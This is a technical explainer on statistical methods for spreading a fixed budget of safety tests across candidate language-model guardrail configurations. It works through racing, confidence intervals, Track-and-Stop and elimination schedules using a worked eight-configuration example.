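# Allocating a limited evaluation budget across many candidate safety configurations

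## What is being allocated, and why the scores are uncertain

A company that deploys a language model usually surrounds it with safeguards that it can change without retraining the model. The company writes a system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before the user's message), adds a filter that blocks some requests or responses, and picks the decoding settings, which control how randomly the model chooses its words. A configuration is one complete set of these choices for a fixed model. To find out which configuration produces the least harm, the company runs test prompts through them and labels each response harmful or not. Each test uses money, computing time, and sometimes a person's attention, so the company must decide how many tests to give each candidate.

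The number of candidate configurations grows quickly with each added setting. Four optional passages in the system prompt, each included or left out, give 16 possible prompts. Combining these with three filter modes gives 48 configurations, the space Abdulkadir (2025) searched in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*. Adding five values of temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's output, would raise the total to 240.

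A developer has K configurations and a total budget of T tests, and will deploy one configuration. Statisticians call the problem of choosing it best-arm identification, after a gambler choosing among slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". Each configuration is an arm and each test is a pull. *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Audibert, Bubeck and Munos, 2010) covers the version with a fixed number of tests, with examples from cosmetics and mobile-phone channels. *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation* (Zhou, Belardi and colleagues, 2024) covers the same problem for prompts and decoding settings, but scores task accuracy rather than safety. Its reason for not measuring everything also applies to safety, because a developer who will deploy only one configuration gains nothing from knowing the exact ranking of the poor ones.

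A configuration's harm rate, p, is the probability that a judge labels its response to a randomly chosen test prompt harmful. The judge can be a person, a classifier or another language model. When the prompts are attacks, people usually report the attack success rate, which *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) defines as the share of responses under attack that the judge classifies as violating. A configuration's gap, Δ, is its harm rate minus that of the safest configuration.

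Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that differences in attack success rate often do not support the conclusions people draw about which system is safer, because the rates are not comparable or the measurements have low validity. A developer comparing its own configurations can make the rates comparable by using the same prompts, judge and definition of harm for all of them, but this does not solve the problem of low validity.

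### Eight configurations and 8,000 tests

The running example has eight configurations with true harm rates of 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18%, and a budget of 8,000 tests. The numbers are invented, but the harm rates are plausible. Maple and colleagues measured unsafe-response rates across eight open-weight models given plain prompts with no attack applied. The rates ranged from 1.56% for violent crimes to 20.31% for sexual content.

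If a configuration has harm rate p and the developer runs n independent tests on it, the observed share of harmful responses has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error beside every evaluation score. The paper also shows that, for two separately tested configurations, the standard error of the difference between their scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

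Suppose each of the two safest configurations gets 100 tests. The standard errors are 1.96 percentage points for the 4% configuration and 2.37 for the 6% one, so the difference between them has a standard error of 3.08 points, about 1.5 times the 2-point gap the developer hopes to see. By an exact binomial calculation, the worse configuration shows fewer harmful responses than the better one in about 21% of such comparisons, and the two tie in another 11%.

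Running the same 100 prompts on both configurations helps, because prompts that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other and that shared variation cancels in the difference, but it doesn't help enough here. Even if every prompt that defeats the safer configuration also defeats the other, the standard error of the difference only falls to 1.4 points, and on average only two of the 100 prompts would distinguish the configurations.

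The table uses the standard normal approximation for two proportions, the kind that *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language-model evaluations, implements. The third column gives the number of tests that each of the two configurations needs for an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. The last column is for a different goal, discussed below.

| True harm rate | Gap to the safest | Tests on each to tell it from the safest | Share of 8,000 tests for equal precision |
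| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | – | – | 401 |
| 6% | 2 points | 1,860 | 589 |
| 8% | 4 points | 550 | 768 |
| 10% | 6 points | 280 | 939 |
| 12% | 8 points | 180 | 1,102 |
| 14% | 10 points | 125 | 1,257 |
| 16% | 12 points | 95 | 1,403 |
| 18% | 14 points | 75 | 1,541 |

The number of tests required grows roughly as 1/Δ², though slightly more slowly because lower harm rates also have smaller variance. Giving each of the eight configurations 1,860 tests would take 14,880 tests, nearly twice the budget. A developer who already knew the harm rates could give the safest configuration 1,860 tests and each of the others only the number in its row, for a total of about 5,000. Adaptive methods, which choose each test based on earlier results, try to get close to that total without knowing the rates in advance.

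### When no harm turns up

The standard error formula fails for a configuration with a clean record. If 100 tests produce no harmful responses, the estimated harm rate and its estimated standard error are both zero, even though the true rate is still uncertain. It is better to calculate how high the harm rate p could be before a clean record became surprising. The chance of n clean tests in a row is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives very nearly 3/n.

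This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* attributes to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators use 3/n as the upper 95% limit on the rate of a side effect that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* restricts the rule to samples above 30 and warns that detecting zero events also depends on how thoroughly anyone looked. That warning applies equally to language models.

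A configuration that produces no harmful responses in 100 tests could still have a harm rate as high as 3%. After 1,000 clean tests, the rate could still be 0.3%, and after using all 8,000 tests on one configuration, it could still be about one in 2,700. These limits also assume that the developer picked the configuration before seeing its test results. If 48 configurations all had a true harm rate of 3%, there would be about a 90% chance that at least one of them produced no harmful responses in 100 tests.

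### Errors that more tests do not remove

Both calculations assume that the n tests are independent, but test sets often contain groups of related questions, and results within a group tend to be similar. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large once he allowed for the grouping. At that ratio, 900 tests give about as much information as 100 independent ones. Miller's result concerns task accuracy, but safety test sets have the same structure. Maple and colleagues built their attack prompts by transforming 264 seed prompts, and attacks made from the same seed are unlikely to be independent.

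The uncertainty in a score also depends on what the score is meant to describe. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. The uncertainty about the wider population is larger because it includes chance in which questions were selected. This larger uncertainty is the relevant one for a developer choosing what to deploy, who cares about prompts that users have yet to write. Rerunning the same prompts reduces only the part that comes from randomness in the model's responses. With 1,000 tests per configuration and 264 distinct prompts, much of the budget would go to such reruns.

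Errors by the judge also shrink the measured gap between configurations. If the judge passes a share m of harmful responses and flags a share f of safe ones, and these shares are the same for every configuration, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (1−m−f). Maple and colleagues report m = 16.4% and f = 37.9% for their automated judge. At those rates, a 2-point gap shrinks to 0.9 points, and telling 4% from 6% takes about 45,000 tests per configuration instead of 1,860. These figures probably overstate the problem in general. A judge that flagged 37.9% of all safe responses would report at least that share of responses as unsafe, but the benchmark's overall measured rate under attack was 18.65%, so the judge must have done better on most of the benchmark than those error rates suggest.

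A judge with the same error rates on every configuration preserves their order, provided m and f sum to less than one. Unequal error rates can reverse that order. If the judge flags 3% more of the safe responses from one configuration, perhaps because its system prompt makes the model wordier, that outweighs a 2-point gap, and running more tests will not correct it. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured how much the choice of judge affects scores on 141 responses to safety prompts. Differences between three judge models accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and their disagreements over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Across his safety and ideology applications, the usual standard errors were 53–70% too small. Some of this error cancels when one judge scores every configuration,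 but a developer would need human labels to find out how much.

### Three goals that pull the tests in different directions

If the goal is to find the safest configuration, most tests should go to the close contenders. An even split is optimal for two configurations, as Audibert and colleagues note, but generally not for three or more. In the example, an even split gives each configuration 1,000 tests and puts the top two in the wrong order about 2% of the time. It also uses 1,000 tests on an 18% configuration that 75 would usually have ruled out.

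A developer might instead want a good estimate of every harm rate, for example to publish them all. Carpentier, Lazaric and colleagues (2015), in *Upper-Confidence-Bound Algorithms for Active Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits*, show that the largest error among the estimates is minimized by giving each configuration tests in proportion to its variance, which for a harm rate p is p(1−p). *A Complexity Measure for Active Learning in Multi-group Mean Estimation* (2026) also compares allocations using variance divided by number of tests. The last column of the table applies the rule to the example. Every rate then has a standard error of 0.98 points, but the worst configuration gets almost four times as many tests as the safest, and the chance of putting the top two in the wrong order rises from 2% to about 7%.

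The remaining goal is to collect as many failures as possible, for instance as training data for a better filter. This is called active search, which *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* (2018) defines as discovering as many members of a desired class as a limited budget allows. A developer who knew the rates would put all 8,000 tests on the 18% configuration and expect 1,440 harmful responses, against 880 from an even split. The developer would learn nothing about which configuration to deploy. A raw count also gives full credit for finding the same failure repeatedly. *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery* (2022) addresses this by making each further discovery of the same kind count for less. These methods come from drug and materials discovery, and their results don't concern AI safety.

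### When to stop, and what the theorems assume

A developer can pose the problem of finding the safest configuration in two ways. Under fixed confidence, the developer sets an acceptable chance of error, δ, and tests until the evidence supports a choice at that level, without knowing in advance how many tests that will take. Under fixed budget, the developer sets the number of tests, T, and tries to make the chance of error as small as possible, but that chance remains unknown because the procedure doesn't certify its answer. Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, describe fixed confidence as a problem of when to stop and fixed budget as a problem of allocating resources. A team with 8,000 tests and a launch date has the fixed-budget problem, for which the main tools are elimination schedules that drop configurations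 in stages.

*Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (Balagopalan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a developer can convert a fixed-confidence method into a fixed-budget one while increasing the number of tests only by logarithmic factors. Some increase of this kind is unavoidable. Carpentier and Locatelli prove that on some problems a fixed-budget method needs more tests by a factor of order log K, because the developer doesn't know beforehand how small the gaps are.

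Most theorems of both kinds assume that each test result is an independent draw from a distribution that stays the same for that configuration. The developer may use all earlier results to choose which configuration to test next, but the new result must be a fresh draw. Related prompts violate this assumption, as does a provider updating the model halfway through testing. A test file sorted by topic also violates it, because a configuration eliminated early might face only prompts about violent crime, while the survivors go on to prompts about sexual content. Shuffling the prompts fixes the sorting problem.

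Audibert and colleagues also assume that one configuration is better than all the others. This assumption matters less in practice, because if two configurations tie for safest, either is a fine choice.

Finally, the scores must lie in a fixed range, such as 0 to 1, or have light tails, meaning that extreme values become rare as quickly as they do under a normal distribution. A harmful-or-not label satisfies this condition automatically because it is always 0 or 1, but it gives an insult and working instructions for a weapon the same score. A developer can distinguish them by scoring severity, in money lost or people hurt, but those scores may not satisfy the condition.

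## Racing: testing until the answer reaches a set confidence

In a race, the developer tests all the configurations side by side and drops each one as soon as the results show, at a chosen level of confidence, that another is better. Maron and Moore named the method in their 1994 paper *Hoeffding Races*, where they used it to choose among prediction models. Racing is a fixed-confidence method, so the developer sets the acceptable chance of error, δ, in advance.

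In each round of the race, the developer draws a prompt at random and runs it on every remaining configuration. The developer then updates each configuration's observed harm rate and puts an interval around it that very probably contains the true rate. Any configuration whose whole interval lies above another's drops out, because its true harm rate is very probably higher. The race ends when one configuration remains, when the prompts run out, or when the intervals are so narrow that the remaining differences don't matter.

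Racing saves more evaluations when the candidates differ more. On a robot-control problem with 95 candidate models, Maron and Moore's race used 15,637 evaluations instead of the 92,340 needed to test everything, and six models survived. On a problem about pool shots, where most of the 95 models were about equally good, the race used 22,095 evaluations instead of 24,605 and left 75 survivors. On all six of their problems, the model that exhaustive testing would have picked was among the survivors. The experiments measured prediction error, not safety.

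### How wide the intervals must be

Maron and Moore took their intervals from an inequality proved by Wassily Hoeffding in 1963. For n independent scores between 0 and 1, the chance that the observed average misses the true one by r or more is at most 2e^(−2nr²). Setting this equal to a chosen error rate δ′ and taking logarithms gives 2nr² = ln(2/δ′), so the interval extends on each side of the observed rate by

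r = √(ln(2/δ′)/(2n)).

Suppose the developer in the running example wants an overall error of at most 5%. There are eight intervals, and the chance that at least one fails is no more than the sum of their separate chances, so each can have δ′ = 0.05/8. With 1,000 tests on each configuration, r is 5.4 percentage points, almost nine times the standard error of the 4% configuration.

Separating the 4% and 6% configurations requires each interval to extend no more than 1 percentage point on either side of its estimate. Solving for n gives ln(320)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 29,000 tests of each configuration. This figure does not account for looking at the results more than once.

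Hoeffding's inequality is so demanding here because it has to hold for any scores between 0 and 1, including those of a configuration that does harm half the time. The variance, p(1−p), is 0.25 at p = 50% but only 0.038 at p = 4%. An empirical Bernstein interval uses the observed variance V instead of the worst case. One standard form is

r = √(2V ln(3/δ′)/n) + 3 ln(3/δ′)/n.

The second term covers the risk that V is an underestimate, and it shrinks quickly as n grows. With this interval, separating 4% from 6% takes about 9,100 tests per configuration, less than a third of Hoeffding's figure. The interval doesn't help with configurations that are clearly worse. Dropping the 18% configuration takes about 630 tests instead of 590, because the second term is still large when n is that small.

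Harmful-or-not labels allow an even tighter interval. *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Garivier and Kaufmann, 2016) describes a race whose interval contains every rate q for which n·kl(p̂, q) is below a threshold, where p̂ is the rate observed in n tests. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, kl(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1−x) ln((1−x)/(1−y)), measures how quickly tests show that the rate is x and not y. With a threshold of ln(2/δ′), 5,400 tests on each configuration are enough.

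The table applies the three intervals to all eight configurations, assuming the observed rates equal the true ones and each interval only has to be valid for a single look at the data.

| Interval | Tests on each to separate 4% from 6% | Tests for the whole race | Configurations left after 8,000 tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hoeffding | 29,000 | 72,000 | 6 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 9,100 | 27,000 | 5 |
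| Kullback–Leibler | 5,400 | 14,600 | 2 |

No version finishes within the budget of 8,000. But the choice of formula determines whether the developer is left with six candidates or two, and changing the formula requires no extra testing.

### Looking at the results more than once

A race checks its intervals repeatedly, and each check is another chance for random variation to eliminate the best configuration. Suppose two configurations have the same harm rate, and a developer runs an ordinary 5% significance test after each batch of results, stopping at the first significant difference. The chance of wrongly finding a difference is about 19% within ten equal batches and 37% within a hundred, and it approaches 100% as the number of batches grows without limit.

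Maron and Moore correct for repeated looks by dividing the permitted error by the number of looks as well as the number of configurations. Allowing for 20 looks raises the Hoeffding and Kullback–Leibler figures in the table by about 52%. Checking after every test raises the Hoeffding requirement for comparing 4% with 6% from 29,000 tests per configuration to about 86,000. Maron and Moore call their bound "extremely pessimistic" because it ignores the overlap between successive looks, even though the results after 1,001 tests are almost the same as after 1,000. The bound also requires the developer to set the maximum number of looks in advance.

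*Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* (Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour, 2006) removes that requirement. Its method, successive elimination, sets the error allowance at look t proportional to δ/(Kt²). The sum of 1/t² over all t is finite, so the total error stays below δ however long the race lasts. Intervals that hold at all sample sizes at once are called time-uniform, and a developer using them can check results at any time and stop for any reason.

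Even-Dar and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1−δ, the race finds the best configuration using a number of tests of order

Σ ln(K/(δΔᵢ))/Δᵢ²,

where the sum runs over the other configurations and Δᵢ is each one's gap to the best. Each configuration therefore costs what its own gap requires.

"Of order" omits a constant, which is large here. With the interval as printed in the paper, separating 4% from 6% would take about 318,000 tests on each configuration. That interval rests on Hoeffding's inequality, and according to the paper, the relative Chernoff bound, another standard result, is sometimes tighter. A developer should keep the structure of the theorem's method but use an interval from another source.

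### Races built for tuning algorithms

The most widely used racing software comes from work on choosing settings for optimization algorithms, where researchers gave up the strict guarantee. *A Racing Algorithm for Configuring Metaheuristics*, by Birattari, Stützle and colleagues, introduced F-Race for this purpose in 2002. F-Race runs all surviving candidates on the same problem, ranks them, and applies the Friedman test, which checks whether some candidates rank consistently better than others. Ranking within each problem removes the effect of differences in difficulty between problems.

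The trial had 256 settings of a route-planning algorithm and enough computing time for 1,280 runs, or five per setting under an even split. F-Race cut the field to an average of 7.9 settings, each by then tested on about 78 problems. A race using t-tests with no correction for multiple comparisons left 31.1 settings, and one using the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error among all the comparisons, left 253.8. F-Race's choices also did better on new problems than either rival's. Birattari and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between F-Race's choices and those of an exhaustive comparison that used about 19,950 runs.

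A strict correction can make a race useless when tests are scarce, as they usually are in safety testing. F-Race gains speed by repeating its test after every problem at the same significance level, but that level is then not the chance of eliminating the best candidate over the whole race. F-Race also compares ranks, which ignore the size of a difference. If the scores measure severity, a configuration that is slightly better on most prompts and disastrous on a few can win.

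The irace software extends F-Race to configuration spaces too large to list. After each race, it creates new candidates near the survivors. *An Analysis of Parameters of irace* describes how the software draws numerical settings from a truncated normal distribution and categorical ones from a discrete distribution. This would suit a search over temperatures and optional system-prompt passages. *The irace Package* adds a rule that the best candidates must be the ones tested on the most problems, which guards against a new candidate winning on a few lucky results.

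### What "correct with probability 1−δ" promises

Garivier and Kaufmann's guarantee requires the method to stop eventually and to name a wrong configuration with probability at most δ, whatever the true rates, as long as one configuration is strictly best. This probability describes the whole procedure. If many developers ran such races with δ = 5%, at most about one in twenty would deploy the wrong configuration, but no single developer could tell from this whether it had chosen wrongly.

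The guarantee covers only which configuration is best under the chosen prompts and judge, so the winner may still be unsafe. In the running example, even a race that makes no errors selects a configuration that does harm on 4% of prompts.

Guaranteeing a set confidence whatever the true rates are takes more tests. If only the 4% and 6% configurations were being compared, 640 tests on each would put them in the wrong order about 5% of the time. A developer who stopped there would be right as often as the guarantee requires, but couldn't know it, because the same number of tests would give the wrong order far more often if the gap were smaller. A fixed-confidence method has to gather enough evidence to rule out the smaller gap too. Garivier and Kaufmann's lower bound implies that this takes an average of at least about 2,500 tests in total for this pair, roughly twice the 1,280 above.

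### The fewest tests any method can use

The bound applies to every method that keeps the promise, however clever. Let μ stand for the true harm rates and τ for the number of tests at which the method stops. Then

E[τ] ≥ T*(μ) · kl(δ, 1−δ).

The second factor is close to ln(1/δ) for small δ and equals 2.65 at δ = 5%. The first measures the difficulty of the problem:

1/T*(μ) = max over w of min over λ of Σ wₐ kl(μₐ, λₐ).

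Here w is a way of dividing the tests among the configurations, and λ is any alternative set of harm rates under which a different configuration would be safest. The sum is the evidence that an average test provides against λ. For a given w, the alternative that is hardest to rule out determines how long testing must last, so the best w maximizes the evidence per test against its hardest alternative.

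For normally distributed scores with variance σ², T* is between one and two times the sum of 2σ²/Δ² over all configurations, where the best configuration is assigned the smallest gap Δ. Theorists therefore summarize difficulty by H1, the sum of 1/Δ² over all configurations except the best. Carpentier and Locatelli note that for small δ, the lower bound and the number of tests the best methods need are both of order H1·ln(1/δ). In the running example, H1 is about 3,780, and the 6% configuration accounts for two-thirds of it.

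For the eight configurations, the exact formula gives a minimum average of about 2,900 tests at δ = 5%. The best division gives 45% of the tests to the safest configuration, 41% to the one with a 6% harm rate, 7% to the one with an 8% harm rate, and the remaining 7% to the other five together. The developer can't follow this plan from the start, because it depends on the harm rates being estimated.

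Garivier and Kaufmann's Track-and-Stop gets around this by estimating the plan during testing. After each test, it recalculates the best division from the current estimates and tests the configuration that is furthest behind its share. Any configuration with fewer than roughly √t of the t tests so far is tested first, so that early bad luck can't exclude it permanently. The method stops when the likelihood ratio between the leader and each rival exceeds a threshold. This ratio measures how much better the data fit the observed order than the reverse. For harmful-or-not labels, requiring the ratio's logarithm to exceed ln(2t(K−1)/δ) keeps the probability of error below δ across all checks. As δ goes to zero, the average number of tests divided by ln(1/δ) approaches T*, which matches the lower bound.

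Developers work at values like δ = 5%, where that limit is not very informative. If the estimates were exactly right and the tests perfectly divided, the proven threshold would stop the running example after about 17,000 tests, nearly six times the lower bound and more than twice the budget. Garivier and Kaufmann also give a lower threshold, ln((ln t + 1)/δ). They had not proved it valid, but found it still overcautious in simulations. It would stop the example after about 5,800 tests, which is within the budget. *A Non-asymptotic Approach to Best-Arm Identification for Gaussian Bandits* (2021) and other later work give bounds that hold at ordinary values of δ.

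In simulations with δ = 10%, Track-and-Stop needed an average of 4,052 tests for one set of four options, while a race with separate Kullback–Leibler intervals needed 9,590. A race that eliminated options using Track-and-Stop's likelihood ratio needed only 4,516, so most of the gain came from using that ratio. On a second problem, with one clear leader and four similar rivals, Track-and-Stop needed 1,406 tests and the likelihood-ratio race needed 3,078. A race has to test its last two options equally often, which was inefficient on that problem. In the running example, the ideal shares of tests for the top two options are 45% and 41%, so an equal split would waste few tests.

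*Cost Aware Best Arm Identification* (2024) points out that Track-and-Stop has to solve for the best division of tests at every step, though this adds little computation when each test already runs a language model. Agrawal, Juneja and Glynn (2019), in *Optimal δ-Correct Best-Arm Selection for General Distributions*, instead do the calculation once per batch, which is how a developer would normally run the tests. They also extend the theory beyond simple labels to scores such as money lost, but only if the developer knows a limit on how heavy the tails are. Without that limit, the expected number of tests can be infinite.

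### When two configurations are nearly equal

The number of tests grows as 1/Δ², so a near-tie can require more tests than any budget allows. Separating a 4.0% configuration from a 4.1% one takes about 1.8 million tests on each, even with Kullback–Leibler intervals and a single look. If the two are exactly equal, a valid race will most likely never end. Dozens of configurations that differ by one sentence in the system prompt will almost certainly include such pairs, and the race would use nearly all its tests on the choice that matters least. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification under Fixed Confidence with Multiple Optima* (2025) adapts Track-and-Stop to exact ties, but that doesn't reduce the number of tests needed to detect a gap of a tenth of a point.

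An older approach avoids this problem by assuming that the best option beats every other by at least a known amount ε. *Selecting the best system and multi-armed bandits* (Glynn and Juneja, 2018) describes this "indifference-zone" approach, which is common in simulation research. A developer comparing similar system prompts has no grounds for assuming such a gap.

A better goal is to accept any configuration within ε of the best. Even-Dar and colleagues show that successive elimination needs only a small change to do this. It stops when one configuration remains, or when each of the k survivors has had on the order of ln(k/δ)/ε² tests, and then returns the survivor with the best score. A rival closer than ε takes about 1/ε² tests instead of 1/Δ², so the race always ends.

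Their other method, Median Elimination, drops the worse half of the configurations after each round, like the fixed-budget method Sequential Halving. It uses a total of order (K/ε²)·ln(1/δ) tests, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor in the worst case. But with ε = 2 percentage points and δ = 5%, the published version would run about 766,000 tests on each configuration in the first round alone.

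A race with Kullback–Leibler intervals does much better in the running example. The developer can stop once the upper end of the leader's interval is no more than ε above the lower end of every rival's. On the same assumptions as the table, this takes about 6,300 tests for ε = 2 points and about 4,800 for ε = 3 points, compared with 14,600 to find the single best configuration. Allowing for 20 looks at the results raises the first two figures to about 9,500 and 7,300, so with 8,000 tests the developer can certify that a choice is within 3 points of the best, but not within 2.

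Whether a 3-point tolerance is acceptable depends on the harm. If the safest configuration has a harm rate of 4%, this tolerance allows deploying one with a rate of 7%, which does harm almost twice as often. That may be acceptable for rude replies, but hardly for instructions that could get someone killed.

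## Elimination schedules for a fixed number of tests

A race ends when the evidence is strong enough, but in the running example the 8,000 tests run out first. An elimination schedule instead sets in advance when to drop configurations, so that testing finishes exactly on budget. The configuration it selects is not guaranteed to be the best, so it is useful to compare schedules by how often they select the wrong one.

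Most of the theorems in this section apply to harmful-or-not labels as well as to right-or-wrong answers, but none of the experiments measured safety.

### How three schedules divide 8,000 tests

Uniform allocation gives every configuration T/K tests and picks the one with the lowest observed harm rate. In the running example, each configuration gets 1,000 tests.

Successive Rejects, which Audibert and colleagues introduced, has K−1 phases. In each phase the developer tests all the survivors equally, then drops the one with the highest harm rate over all its tests so far. By the end of phase k, every survivor has had

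n_k = (T − K) / (L × (K + 1 − k))

tests, rounded up, where L = 1/2 + (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K). For eight configurations L is 2.22. The developer drops one configuration when each has had 451 tests, and drops the others when the survivors have had 515, 601, 721, 901, 1,202 and 1,802.

*Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013) introduced Sequential Halving. For K configurations, it divides the budget equally among log₂K rounds (rounded up), divides each round's tests equally among the remaining configurations, and drops the worse half after each round. Eight configurations take three rounds of about 2,667 tests. All eight get 333 tests each in the first round, the best four get another 666 each in the second, and the last two get another 1,333 each in the third.

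The table shows how many tests each configuration receives if the schedules drop them in the true order.

| True harm rate | Uniform | Successive Rejects | Sequential Halving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 1,000 | 1,802 | 2,332 |
| 6% | 1,000 | 1,802 | 2,332 |
| 8% | 1,000 | 1,202 | 999 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 901 | 999 |
| 12% | 1,000 | 721 | 333 |
| 14% | 1,000 | 601 | 333 |
| 16% | 1,000 | 515 | 333 |
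| 18% | 1,000 | 451 | 333 |
| Chance of a wrong choice | 2% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The last row uses the normal approximation. Almost all of the risk is that the 6% configuration looks safer than the 4% one. The 2-percentage-point gap between them is 2.05 standard errors with 1,000 tests on each, 2.76 with 1,802 and 3.14 with 2,332.

Dropping the safest configuration in an earlier phase is much less likely. When three configurations remain, for example, Successive Rejects drops the safest only if both of the others look better after 1,202 tests, which happens less than once in 50,000 runs.

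Sequential Halving does better than Successive Rejects here only if the developer includes the results of earlier rounds in the final comparison. With only the last round's 1,333 tests, the chance of a wrong choice would be about 0.9%, three times that of Successive Rejects.

These differences matter less than they appear to, because a wrong choice in this example nearly always means deploying the 6% configuration instead of the 4% one. Audibert and colleagues measure a method by its regret, the expected gap between the best option and the chosen one. The regret is about 2% of 2 percentage points, or 0.04 points, for uniform allocation and 0.006 points for Successive Rejects. A developer with 8,000 tests and these eight configurations would do nearly as well with an even split as with Successive Rejects.

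### What the proofs guarantee

Audibert and colleagues prove that Successive Rejects picks a wrong configuration with probability at most

(K(K−1)/2) × exp(−(T−K)/(L × H2)).

H2 is the largest value of i/Δ², where Δ is a configuration's gap and i is its rank by gap, with the safest ranked 1. The 6% configuration ranks second, so its value is 2/0.02² = 5,000. The 8% configuration ranks third, so its value is 3/0.04² = 1,875. The rest have smaller values, so H2 is 5,000.

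With 8,000 tests, the exponential is 0.49. There are eight configurations, so the factor multiplying it is 28, and the bound is 13.6. A probability can't exceed 1, so the theorem gives no information about this example, where the real chance of error is about 0.3%.

The proof shows where the bound loses precision. When phase k ends, the developer has dropped only k−1 configurations, so at least one of the k worst remains. If the developer then drops the safest configuration, it must have looked worse than that survivor. The proof bounds the chance of this for each of the k worst configurations and sums these bounds over all phases, for a total of 28 comparisons. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of each mistaken comparison to exp(−n_k × Δ²), and the phase lengths ensure that none of these probabilities exceeds exp(−(T−K)/(L × H2)).

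The proof then uses the risk of the worst comparison for all 28. Using each configuration's own gap instead lowers the bound from 13.6 to 0.76, which is below 1 but still too high to be useful.

Most of the remaining error comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes a fair coin's variance of 0.25 here, as in racing. The 4% and 6% configurations have an average variance of 0.047, so each test gives about five times as much information about the difference between them as the inequality assumes. After 1,802 tests on each, the inequality guarantees only that the chance of ranking the two in the wrong order is at most 49%.

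Barrier, Garivier and Stoltz (2022) remove this assumption in *On Best-Arm Identification with a Fixed Budget in Non-Parametric Multi-Armed Bandits*. For two harm rates p and q, they replace Δ² with the minimum of kl(x, p) + kl(x, q) over all rates x between p and q, where kl is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that gave the tightest racing intervals. For rates of 4% and 6%, this minimum is 0.00213, compared with 0.0004 for Δ². Their theorem describes how fast the error falls as the budget grows without limit, but for harmful-or-not labels the same quantity also bounds the error of each comparison at any sample size. Using it in the sum of 28 comparisons lowers the total from 76% to 2.2%.

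Even that figure can be improved. The safest configuration is eliminated only if it looks worse than every other remaining configuration, but the proof uses only one of these comparisons. Wang, Tzeng and Proutiere (2023) use all of them in *Best Arm Identification with Fixed Budget*. In an example with three options that succeed 90%, 10% and 10% of the time, this raises the guaranteed rate at which the error shrinks, from 0.16 to 0.21 per test.

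The published bounds are also a poor guide to which schedule is best. *An Algorithm for Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification with Combinatorial Exploration* (Parupudi and Ghatak, 2025) gives the bound for uniform allocation as (K−1) × exp(−TΔ²/(2K)), where Δ is the smallest gap, and the bound for Sequential Halving as 3 log₂K × exp(−T/(8 × H2 × log₂K)). The table evaluates all three bounds for the running example.

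| Schedule | Bound at 8,000 tests | Tests needed for a bound of 5% | Approximate true error at 8,000 tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 5.7 | 198,000 | 2% |
| Successive Rejects | 13.6 | 70,000 | 0.3% |
| Sequential Halving | 8.4 | 623,000 | 0.1% |

Sequential Halving has by far the weakest guarantee at a 5% error but the best actual performance. Its bound contains a factor of 8 that is needed for the proof but doesn't reflect how the method behaves. The factor in front of the bound is smaller than for Successive Rejects, growing with log K rather than K². Parupudi and Ghatak conclude that Successive Rejects is better for large budgets and that Sequential Halving handles many options better. They base this on upper bounds, which can be far from the methods' actual performance, as the running example shows.

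A developer can't evaluate these formulas before testing because they all depend on the unknown gaps. In practice, they are useful for showing which features make a problem hard. A simulation with guessed harm rates takes a few minutes and gives a much better estimate of the chance of error.

### Crowded fields and equal gaps

Elimination helps most when the best configuration has one close rival and the rest are much worse. Suppose a developer has 48 configurations, with harm rates of 4% and 6% for the best two and 18% for the other 46. An even split of 8,000 tests gives each configuration 166, and the 6% configuration looks safer than the 4% one about 20% of the time. Successive Rejects gives every configuration at least 42 tests, which is enough to begin removing the 18% ones, and leaves 1,005 for each of the last two. This reduces the chance of error to about 2%, the same as splitting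 the 8,000 tests evenly among only eight configurations.

H2 explains the difference. It stays at 5,000 after the change because 48/0.14² is only about 2,450. The error of uniform allocation depends instead on K/Δ², where Δ is the smallest gap, and this rises from 20,000 to 120,000. An elimination schedule uses few tests on poor candidates, while uniform allocation tests them as often as good ones.

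In the opposite case, every rival is equally close to the best configuration. Elimination then helps less, because there are no obviously bad configurations to drop early, and it risks dropping the best one after an unlucky start. Parupudi and Ghatak note that uniform allocation has a moderately better bound in this case.

*On Universally Optimal Algorithms for A/B Testing* (Wang, Ariu and Proutiere, 2024) gives firmer evidence because it derives exactly how fast the error of Successive Rejects shrinks as the budget grows. For three options with success rates of 50%, 30% and 30%, cutting the error by a factor of e (2.72) takes about 70.4 further tests with uniform allocation and about 71.1 with Successive Rejects, or 1% more.

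Their formula suggests a larger advantage when there are more options. For eight options with equal gaps and normally distributed scores, the error of Successive Rejects shrinks about a fifth more slowly than that of uniform allocation. But this comparison applies to very large budgets and can mislead at ordinary ones. Suppose one configuration has a harm rate of 4% and the other seven have 6%. With 8,000 tests, uniform allocation picks one of the seven about 10% of the time. Successive Rejects does so at most 6% of the time, a bound found by adding up the chances of a mistake in each phase.

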